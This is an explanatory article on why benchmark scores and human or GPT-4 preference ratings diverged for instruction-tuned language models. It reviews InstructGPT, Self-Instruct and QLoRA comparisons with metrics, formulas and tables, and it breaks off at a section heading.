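# Why benchmark scores and human preference ratings disagreed about instruction-tuned language models

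## Instruction tuning and the two ways of scoring its results

Instruction tuning trains a language model that can only continue text to respond to requests. In 2022 and 2023 several research groups applied it to the same pretrained models, using different collections of example requests and responses, and graded the results in two ways. One was to count correct answers on a fixed test, or benchmark. The other was to ask people, or a second language model, how good a response was or which of two responses was better. Which collection appeared to produce the better model often depended on the grading method. Training on reformatted academic datasets tended to raise benchmark scores but lose the comparisons, while training on chat conversations won the comparisons, often with little gain on the benchmarks. The pattern has exceptions, some of which depend on the benchmark used.

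### From base model to instruction-tuned model

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on general text but not yet instruction-tuned. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of one), so it responds to a question with text that might plausibly follow, which may not be a useful answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from LLaMA-13B, a Meta base model. When asked for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B produced a numbered list in which every item began with increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after training on chat conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment.

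Instruction tuning initially had a narrower aim than chat. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to perform a type of task it had never trained on, from a plain description of the task. Their model FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. When the researchers trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, performance on new tasks fell substantially.

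Mechanically, instruction tuning is more next-token prediction, with a restriction on which tokens count. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper that introduced the Tülu models, set out each training example as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

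where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. The factor $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant's response and 0 if it belongs to the user's prompt. The model therefore takes the prompt as context, but its errors in predicting the prompt cost nothing. In a conversation with several turns, every response counts, and the model predicts each one from all that came before it.

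So anything the model learns about how to write comes from the responses. It learns their vocabulary and layout, and also their length, because each response ends with a marker that the model has to predict like any other token. A model trained on one-word responses learns to write one word and stop.

### Where the examples come from

In 2021, the easiest way to get instructions paired with responses was to convert datasets that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had already built to test particular skills. Each row of such a dataset has named fields, and a template is a sentence with gaps for them. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) gives this template for datasets about logical inference: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" When the gaps are filled with "A woman is playing the cello"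 and "A woman is making music", the desired response is "yes". The other possible labels become "maybe" and "no". Sanh and colleagues' Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and they trained a family of models called T0 on part of it. The FLAN data of Wei and colleagues covered 62 datasets with ten templates each. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of labelled film reviews also yielded requests to write a review.

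For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors and gave each a longer definition, 57 words on average, along with examples of right and wrong outputs. One task asks for the tool that completes an analogy, so the response to "eat: fork. cook: ?" is "pan". Other tasks call for a title or a rewritten question, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the collection leans towards short responses. For *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) merged FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions and added data for reasoning, dialogue and programming. Some of their templates ask for a chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before its final answer. The merged collection, which later comparisons call FLAN V2, is templated data, as are the three collections it combines.

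Chat data consist of conversations between a user and an assistant. For Open Assistant, volunteers wrote both sides. One might type "My sourdough keeps coming out flat, what am I doing wrong?" and another, playing the assistant, would reply with a few paragraphs on yeast and proving times. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who also supplied 461,292 ratings of message quality.

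ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems. Real users wrote the prompts, which Wang and colleagues found included requests for programming help, advice on formatting a résumé, pronunciation tips and fan fiction. A user might paste in a failing Python function and ask for a fix, and ChatGPT would reply with corrected code and an explanation. LMSYS made *Vicuna* (2023) by fine-tuning LLaMA on such conversations for about $300. It never released the exact training set, so other researchers have worked with a reconstruction.

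A language model can also write the requests. The method in *Self-Instruct* (2022) has a pretrained model invent tasks and answer them, then trains on the filtered results. It aims for instructions such as "Write an essay about school safety." The process starts from 175 handwritten instructions and discards new ones that are poor or repetitive (*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2023). Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the same approach in *Alpaca* to train LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples for under $600, but took the responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. Training examples with responses from a stronger model are called imitation data, which includes Alpaca's examples and most of ShareGPT.

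### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, as scored by an automatic rule. The evaluator turns each question into a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it to show the model the task and the form the answer should take.

The evaluator then needs an answer to grade, and the details of how it is obtained can shift the score considerably. With multiple-choice questions, the model need not write anything. Sanh and colleagues computed the probability that T0 gave to each option and took the most likely one as its choice. Wei and colleagues noted that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and leave little for the word itself, so they listed the permitted options in the prompt. For other questions, the model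 writes freely and a program extracts the answer. In the Tülu study, the program took the last number in the response to a maths problem. On a set of reasoning tasks, it took the first word after the phrase "So the answer is", or the whole response if the phrase was missing.

Accuracy is the percentage of answers that are correct. Exact match accepts an answer only if its text equals the reference answer, so a small difference in formatting can make an answer count as wrong. For instance, a worked example in Super-NaturalInstructions marks "(A)" as invalid because the instruction asked for "A". F1 gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the response's words that match the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the response contains, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. ROUGE-L applies a similar calculation to the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same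 order.

Programs need a different rule, because two correct ones may look nothing alike. The evaluator runs them against tests. The score pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. With $n$ attempts, of which $c$ pass, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 attempts out of 20 pass, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.76, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

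Six benchmarks recur in the comparisons.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice answers in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | The number that solves a grade-school maths word problem | Exact match |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Answers to 23 kinds of reasoning problem on which Google's PaLM model fell below human raters | Exact match |
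| TyDiQA | Answers to questions in 11 languages, often with a passage that contains the answer | F1 |
| HumanEval | A Python function that fits a written description, for 164 problems | pass@k |
| Natural Questions | Short factual answers to real Google search queries | Exact match |

Automatic scores of this kind can agree closely with human opinion. Super-NaturalInstructions asked crowdworkers whether a model's output was at least as good as the reference, and the results for several methods correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998. But the crowdworkers were judging outputs on the benchmark's own tasks against its own references, and were not asked to rate the model as an assistant.

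### How a preference rating comes about

Preference ratings cover requests that have no single right answer, so people have to read the responses. The simplest method is to score each response on a scale. For InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7. Another method is to judge whether each response is acceptable, which in the Tülu study meant that it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. The Tülu raters also compared pairs of responses and decided whether one was clearly more helpful, slightly more helpful or tied with the other. Raters can find two responses acceptable and still nearly always prefer one of them.

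A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a model's response is chosen over that of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval, which the Tülu study used, has 805 prompts and uses text-davinci-003 as the baseline. A 50% win rate on AlpacaEval means that a model's responses were chosen as often as the baseline's, but it doesn't measure how many were correct.

AlpacaEval gets its choices from an LLM judge, a language model, usually GPT-4, that rates or compares responses in place of a person. LMSYS was early to use one, and announced that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, while conceding in a footnote that this rested on a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". Zheng and colleagues examined the practice more carefully. In their pairwise prompt, the judge compares two answers to a question on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then names a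 winner or a tie. In another version, it scores a single answer from 1 to 10. The order of the answers often changed the verdict. When GPT-4 saw pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, so the researchers ran each comparison twice and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. With ties set aside, GPT-4 then agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

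Where many models meet in many pairings, a win rate against one rival no longer suffices. Zheng and colleagues also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models, votes for the better response and only then learns which models they were. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Votes like these can feed an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

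$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 0.64, which means A should win about 64% of the time if there are no ties. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%. After each vote A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. An unexpected win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction.

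### One question, two answers

Suppose the question is "Who painted The Night Watch?" and the reference answer is "Rembrandt van Rijn". One model responds with exactly those three words. Another writes:

Rembrandt van Rijn finished The Night Watch in Amsterdam in 1642, when he was in his mid-thirties and one of the best-known portrait painters in the Dutch Republic. The painting shows a company of the city's civic guard, led by Captain Frans Banninck Cocq, preparing to march out. Most group portraits of the period lined their sitters up in rows, but Rembrandt showed his in motion and lit the captain strongly. The popular title is misleading, since the scene takes place by day and looked like night only because the varnish had darkened.

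Exact match gives the short answer full marks and the long one zero, unless a program first extracts the name from it. F1 is 1 for the short answer. The long answer has 97 words, of which 3 match the reference, so $P$ is 3/97, $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.06. ROUGE-L gives the same two scores. If the question were multiple choice and the evaluator compared the probabilities of four painters' names, the models could tie, because neither would write anything. Pass@k does not apply because there is no code to run.

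Raters who judge acceptability should pass both answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, the long answer would probably score higher, though a rater who wanted only the name might prefer the short one. The long answer would probably also win a pairwise comparison, and a win rate would count one win whether the rater thought it clearly or only slightly better. An LLM judge using the pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues is told to disregard length but also to consider depth and level of detail, and the three-word answer has little of either. If the second model won 64% of such comparisons, with no ties, its Elo lead would settle at about 100 points.

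Changing 1642 in the long answer to 1652, an incorrect date, does not change its exact match, F1 or ROUGE-L scores. The answer may no longer be rated acceptable, and may lose the comparison, but only if the rater or the judge notices the error.

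## The first comparisons, on GPT-3 in 2022

Human ratings of models trained purely on templated data are rare. Most come from two 2022 papers, both of which used the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the base model. In March, OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models that it had trained on FLAN and T0 data. In December, *Self-Instruct* ran a similar comparison with T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions data. The second comparison is more useful here because it put the same models through both a benchmark and a human evaluation, which OpenAI did not do for its FLAN and T0 models.

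### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three stages. First, about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote responses to nearly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The paper calls a model trained only this way SFT, for supervised fine-tuning. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict which response a labeler would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a supervised model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

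For the templated models, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on FLAN's 1.2 million examples and, separately, on T0 data, which it cut from 96 million examples to about a million to make the two datasets comparable. The researchers saved copies of each model during training, used the reward model to score each copy's responses to held-out prompts, and kept the highest-scoring copy, which in both cases had been trained on 896,000 examples. If anything, this favored the templated models, since it selected them for the labelers' preferences. The FLAN model's reward levelled off after about 400,000 examples, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

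The labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, give or take 4 points. They preferred the FLAN model to SFT 29.8% of the time, the T0 model to SFT 26.8% of the time, and InstructGPT to SFT 73.4% of the time. The paper's introduction describes the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than SFT, which understates a preference for SFT of roughly 70 to 30.

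Templated training on 896,000 academic examples did help. On the 1-to-7 quality scale, labelers rated both models above GPT-3 with a bare prompt. But the models scored only about as well as GPT-3 did when its prompt began with a few well-chosen examples of instructions and responses. Two of the researchers had competed to find that opening text, and each spent an hour on it.

Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. First, public NLP datasets mostly cover tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, with requests such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Second, they argued that academic datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as what real users type.

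The explanation about the mix of tasks is plausible, but OpenAI didn't test it. If the FLAN model had matched InstructGPT on the 18% of prompts that resembled its training data, InstructGPT would have needed to win about 84% of the remaining comparisons to reach 78% overall. Win rates by prompt type would show whether that happened, but the paper doesn't give them for the templated models.

The paper gives no benchmark scores for the FLAN and T0 models either. Its appendix reports automatic results on more than a dozen datasets, but only for GPT-3, SFT and the models trained with reinforcement learning. Evidence that training on the FLAN and T0 datasets raises benchmark scores has to come from elsewhere, such as the original FLAN and T0 experiments, which used other base models.

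### Reinforcement learning and the choice of prompts

InstructGPT's last stage of training aimed directly at the labelers' preferences, which gave it an advantage unrelated to templates. This can't explain the whole gap, because SFT had no reinforcement learning and still beat both templated models comfortably. SFT trained on 12,725 prompts, each repeated 16 times, while the templated models had seen about 70 times as many distinct examples.

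Long demonstrations don't seem to explain SFT's lead. The labelers' responses averaged 38 tokens on prompts they wrote themselves and 88 on customers' prompts, about the length of a sentence or a short paragraph. But the responses in some templated data are one-word labels, so length may have played some part.

The choice of prompts is harder to dismiss. OpenAI tested the models on prompts that its customers had typed into a web page for trying out an earlier InstructGPT model. It split the prompts by customer, so nobody who supplied training prompts also supplied test prompts. Even so, the training and test prompts were the same general kind of request, from people who had chosen to use a model trained on labelers' demonstrations, and a FLAN model had not been trained on such requests.

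This advantage was smaller for SFT than for InstructGPT. Customers wrote only 1,430 of SFT's training prompts, and labelers wrote the other 11,295. But labelers based some of their prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models, so the labelers' prompts also resembled the test prompts to some extent.

OpenAI checked its comparison with plain GPT-3 in two ways. It brought in new labelers who had produced no training data, and it tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for InstructGPT. Neither changed the result much. The published checks don't include the FLAN and T0 models, so the finding about templated data covers only one company's customers and one group of raters. In that setting, there is still strong evidence that labelers favored a model trained on a small set of demonstrations of what customers wanted far more than one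 trained on a large set of academic tasks.

### InstructGPT's own losses on benchmarks

Training GPT-3 to please the labelers lowered its scores on some public datasets, a drop OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The table shows four of these datasets at the 175-billion-parameter size. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that the passages don't answer. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a description. BLEU, the translation score, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

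| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

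The losses weren't universal. On RTE, a test of logical inference between sentences, reinforcement learning alone raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 70.4%.

The last two columns differ because OpenAI found a partial remedy, which was to keep training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

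Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a text. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting from the supervised model it started from, whose probabilities are $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The $\gamma$ term rewards the model for predicting $z$, a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives reinforcement learning alone, and InstructGPT used a value of 27.8.

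In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not, and it sharply reduced the reward. Keeping the model close to the supervised model was therefore no substitute for continued training on pretraining text. At full size, zero-shot DROP and translation scores did not fully recover.

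The remedy raised zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 16 points, but Ouyang and colleagues found no large change in labeler preference. Plain GPT-3 came last in labeler preference but first on three of the four zero-shot tests in the table. Benchmark scores and labeler preferences could therefore disagree even among models with no templated training.

The DROP results hint at why. SFT scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 when the prompt contained only the question and its passage, but slightly above it when the prompt also included four more passages with solved questions. SFT could evidently still do the reading and arithmetic, but without the examples it seems to have lacked a cue to answer in the expected form, such as "25 to 44" for an age group. With the same examples, the model from reinforcement learning alone scored more than 7 points below GPT-3, so the form of its answers may only partly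 explain its lower score.

### Self-Instruct's two tests

*Self-Instruct* fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. One model was trained on 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 had generated itself. Two others were trained on 50,000 examples each, one from the T0 data and one from Super-NaturalInstructions, and a fourth on the generated instructions combined with the Super-NaturalInstructions sample. The paper also tested text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT that it describes as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

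Their benchmark was 119 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks that none of the models had trained on, with 100 questions per task. Each prompt gave the task's definition and no worked examples, and the score was ROUGE-L.

For the human evaluation, some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions based on everyday uses such as email, entertainment and programming. One was to plan a road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles, and another was to create a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. Each response received a grade of A (valid and satisfying), B (acceptable with minor flaws), C (relevant but with significant errors) or D (irrelevant or invalid).

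| What GPT-3 trained on | ROUGE-L | Rated A | Rated A or B | Rated D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 6.8 | 0% | 0.4% | 74% |
| T0 data | 37.9 | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| Generated instructions | 39.9 | 44% | 64% | 10% |
| Human demonstrations (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 | 51% | 69% | 7% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 29% | 41% | 27% |
| Generated instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 | 33% | 54% | 12% |

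GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored almost 10 points higher on the benchmark than GPT-3 trained on the generated instructions, but its share of acceptable responses was 23 points lower. With 252 instructions, the sampling error on a gap between two models is around 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. The 5-point gap between the model trained on the generated instructions and text-davinci-001 could easily be noise.

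The cleanest comparison in the table is between training on the generated instructions with and without the Super-NaturalInstructions sample, because the generated data stay the same. With the sample added, ROUGE-L rose by 11.7 points, while the share of acceptable responses fell from 64% to 54%.

The reversal doesn't extend to templated data in general. The T0 model was the weakest of the tuned models on both tests. Without the two models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, the remaining four rank in the same order on the benchmark and in the human ratings, so all of the disagreement comes from models trained on the benchmark's own style of task.

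The researchers attributed those models' high scores to training instructions that resembled the test instructions in style and formatting. The effect was large enough that Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, scored 46.0 and beat text-davinci-001, which was about 16 times its size.

Untuned GPT-3's score of 6.8 is another sign of how much the scores depended on form. The researchers found that it produced repetitive, irrelevant text and didn't stop when it should have. GPT-3 had scored 45.0 in earlier tests on the same benchmark, where each prompt included two worked examples.

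Accuracy doesn't explain why the generated instructions did better, either. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 54% were entirely valid, and 42% had a wrong or unacceptable output. Replacing the outputs with better ones from a later InstructGPT model raised the share of A ratings from 44% to 54%. But GPT-3 earned an A on 31% of the instructions after training on just the 175 handwritten seed tasks, slightly more than after training on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions.

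### Raters who wrote the questions

The two people who gave these ratings had a stake in the result, because they had co-written the paper and helped write the 252 instructions. To limit bias, they rated the responses in random order, with the models' names removed and a reference answer alongside, and worked independently after agreeing on standards. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.57 across the four grades and 0.75 on whether a response was acceptable, meaning an A or a B. The published percentages come from one rater, and the other's ratings showed the same trends.

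Graders may have recognised some models even with the names hidden, since a model trained on short academic answers can be easy to identify. The wording of a response could also affect its grade. One instruction was to complete an aphorism that begins "two things are infinite". The response "the universe and human stupidity" received a B. Another response put the same words in a full sentence, added Einstein's name and received an A, although it supplied no more of the original quotation.

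A terse model could lose many A ratings in this way, so the combined share of A and B ratings is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still wide. Terseness alone also wouldn't normally earn a D, the rating for irrelevant or invalid responses, yet raters gave a D to 27% of the Super-NaturalInstructions model's responses, against 10% for the model trained on generated instructions.

The researchers and their labmates had also written the 175 seed tasks, so the test and the seeds for the generated data came from the same group of people. On average, a seed instruction had a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34 with its closest match among the 252 test instructions, and 0.21 with its closest match in Super-NaturalInstructions. Only one seed instruction, "answer the following question", appeared word for word in the human test, and the questions that followed it were different. This resemblance probably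 contributed to the 31% result for the seeds alone.

None of this helps explain why text-davinci-001 did well. It had no connection with the seed tasks, yet it produced acceptable responses far more often than either model trained only on templated data. Its successors did better still, with acceptable responses 83% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 88% for text-davinci-003. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003 but trained text-davinci-002 without it, on human demonstrations and model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Both successors had other advantages, such as newer training data, so their lead is weaker evidence than that of text-davinci-001.

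The evidence for the generated instructions themselves is weaker. They worked well for training GPT-3, the model that had written them, but poorly when the Tülu researchers used them to train LLaMA in 2023.

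## Eight datasets compared in the QLoRA study

The comparisons on GPT-3 depended on a model that only OpenAI could run. LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023, let university groups train and test many versions of one base model themselves. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) did this in May with eight instruction datasets. The paper's method, also called QLoRA, stores the base model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, leaves them fixed, and trains a small set of added weights called adapters. This cuts the memory needed to fine-tune the largest LLaMA from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one GPU.

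The saving made it practical to train LLaMA at four sizes (7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or 7B to 65B) on every dataset. The paper reports MMLU scores for all 32 models and GPT-4 ratings for 17 of them. At every size, training on FLAN v2 gave the highest MMLU score and the lowest GPT-4 rating.

### The datasets and the training

FLAN v2 was the only templated dataset of the eight. It holds more than 15 million examples, so Dettmers and colleagues used a sample. Open Assistant supplied chat data. They kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,209 examples, and gave the name Guanaco to the models they trained on them. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is also chat data, with two assistant replies to each message and a person's choice between them. Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions contain text generated by language models. Longform pairs human-written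 documents with instructions that a model wrote to fit them, and Chip2 mixes code, lists, school maths and other material.

The researchers trained all the models with a supervised loss alone, even when the data included human preferences. Reinforcement learning, which had complicated the comparison with InstructGPT, therefore can't explain Guanaco's ratings. Copying ChatGPT can't explain them either, because Open Assistant's rules forbade volunteers from using GPT models. The researchers also searched the Open Assistant data for the test prompts and found no overlap.

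Some training settings differed between datasets. Based on the batch sizes and step counts, each FLAN v2 model trained on 160,000 examples and each Guanaco model on 30,000, or about three passes through the Open Assistant data. The length limit was 128 tokens for a FLAN v2 response and 512 for Open Assistant text. That limit can't be the main reason for the ratings, since Alpaca had the same 128-token limit as FLAN v2 and was rated far higher, while Longform had a limit of 1,024 and was rated lower than Alpaca.

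Guanaco was trained on the users' messages as well as the responses, while most of the other models were trained only on responses. In a side experiment with 7B models on four other datasets, including the prompts in the loss lowered MMLU scores by 1.1 points on average. This choice, rather than the conversations themselves, may explain part of Guanaco's small deficit on MMLU.

### The Vicuna test

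The researchers tested the models on MMLU with five solved examples in each prompt. For the preference ratings, they used the 80 prompts that LMSYS had used to launch Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote these prompts, and LMSYS picked ten for each of eight categories, which included roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). For example, the models had to say how many atoms are in a grain of salt, and to imagine being a time traveler from the year 3000 and describe the technology.

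GPT-4 reads a question with two responses, one from ChatGPT and one from the model being tested, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The model's result is its total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. In LMSYS's original run, Vicuna-13B scored 638 points over the 80 questions and ChatGPT scored 693, so Vicuna-13B's result was 92%.

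This percentage isn't a win rate, and it can exceed 100%. GPT-4 scored 114.5% in the QLoRA study. LMSYS warned from the start that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and maths answers.

### The two rankings

Only the 13B models have both scores for all eight datasets. In the table, the Vicuna score is the model's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| Training data | MMLU, 13B | Vicuna score, 13B | MMLU, 65B | Vicuna score, 65B |
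|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.9 | – | 63.4 | – |
| FLAN v2 | 51.4 | 47.0% | 63.9 | 48.4% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 48.1 | 60.5% | 61.3 | – |
| Alpaca | 47.8 | 69.4% | 62.5 | 70.7% |
| Open Assistant (Guanaco) | 46.4 | 90.4% | 62.2 | 99.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.6 | 62.5% | 60.1 | – |
| Longform | 43.2 | 53.6% | 59.7 | – |
| Chip2 | 41.6 | 59.5% | 59.8 | – |
| Self-Instruct | 33.3 | 49.1% | 56.7 | – |

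FLAN v2, Alpaca and Open Assistant each have an MMLU score and a GPT-4 rating at every model size. At every size, FLAN v2 scores highest of the three on MMLU, followed by Alpaca and then Open Assistant, and the GPT-4 ratings reverse that order.

At 65B, FLAN v2 led Open Assistant by 1.7 points on MMLU but trailed it by 51 points on the Vicuna score, which is based on GPT-4's ratings. The MMLU lead was 7.9 points at 7B and shrank with each larger model, while the Vicuna gap never fell below 42 points.

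At 65B, FLAN v2's MMLU lead over Guanaco, the model trained on Open Assistant, is weak. When the researchers repeated the FLAN v2 training with the base model in 16 bits, the model scored 62.5, only 0.3 above Guanaco and below the base model before fine-tuning. The largest models therefore support a weaker claim than the usual one. Training on either dataset left MMLU about the same, but GPT-4 rated the FLAN v2 model at half of ChatGPT's level and Guanaco near parity. The clear benchmark gain from templated data is at 7B, where FLAN v2 raised MMLU from 35.1 to 44.5.

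The amount of data doesn't explain that gain. In another side experiment at 7B, the researchers cut FLAN v2 and Chip2 to 50,000 examples each, and FLAN v2 still led by more than 7 points on MMLU. They conclude that data quality matters far more than quantity, citing the success of the 9,209 Open Assistant examples. "Quality" is a doubtful word here, because FLAN v2 is the better dataset when judged by MMLU. They also refer to a dataset's "suitability" for a task, which fits the results better.

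Self-Instruct's generated instructions had worked well for GPT-3 in earlier research, but fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on them lowered its MMLU score by 13.6 points. The dataset also received the second-lowest rating from GPT-4.

### "Partial orthogonality"

Dettmers and colleagues describe the two tests as showing "partial orthogonality". In statistics, two measures are orthogonal if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. The researchers explain that a strong MMLU score does not imply a strong chatbot score, or the reverse.

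Guanaco-7B answered 36.6% of the MMLU questions correctly, where guessing gets 25%, but GPT-4 rated its answers on the Vicuna benchmark at 87.0% of ChatGPT's level. The 65B model trained on FLAN v2 answered 63.9% of the MMLU questions correctly but scored 48.4% on Vicuna. From 7B to 65B, the FLAN v2 models' MMLU score rose by 19 points, but their Vicuna scores improved little, at 44.8%, 47.0%, 38.0% and 48.4% in order of model size.

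The disagreement is only partial, and nearly all of it comes from one dataset, FLAN v2. Across the eight datasets at 13B, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Without FLAN v2, it rises to 0.71, though seven datasets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Self-Instruct's own comparison on GPT-3 also showed the conflict only in models trained on the benchmark's style of task.

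The researchers explain the disagreement by arguing that a model does well on whichever test its training data resemble. They consider FLAN v2 close to MMLU and far from chat, and Chip2 the opposite. The FLAN v2 results fit this explanation, but the Chip2 results fit less well, since the 13B model trained on it came seventh of eight on MMLU and only fifth on the Vicuna prompts. Open Assistant would have been a better example of a dataset close to chat and far from MMLU.

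Resemblance to chat can't fully explain Guanaco's score, because HH-RLHF also consists of conversations. GPT-4 scored the 13B model trained on it 28 points below Guanaco, which was trained on Open Assistant, and 7 points below the model trained on Alpaca, whose examples are single instructions with single responses.

### The missing human ratings

Dettmers and colleagues also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare responses to the Vicuna prompts. The tournament in the main results covered eight systems: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Vicuna-13B and the four sizes of Guanaco. It included no model trained on FLAN v2 or Alpaca. The human votes support Guanaco's high standing, though they ranked some systems in a different order than GPT-4 did, but the low rating of FLAN v2 comes only from GPT-4.

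An earlier human comparison still gives some reason to believe GPT-4's result. OpenAI's labelers had preferred a model trained on demonstrations to one trained on an earlier version of the FLAN data by about 70 to 30. That gap is smaller than the one between 99.3% and 48.4%, but a preference share and a ratio of scores are different quantities, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-4 is harsher than people on models trained on templated data.

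The paper also has no Vicuna benchmark score for LLaMA without instruction tuning, which would show whether FLAN v2 training improved the answers a little or made them worse. The closest comparison is from LMSYS's original run, where GPT-4 gave untuned LLaMA-13B 513 points and Vicuna 694, so LLaMA got 74% of Vicuna's total. In the QLoRA study, the 13B model trained on FLAN v2 got about half of Vicuna's percentage. The two runs used different opponents and handled answer order differently, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4 may have rated the FLAN v2 model below the base model.

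### The order of the answers

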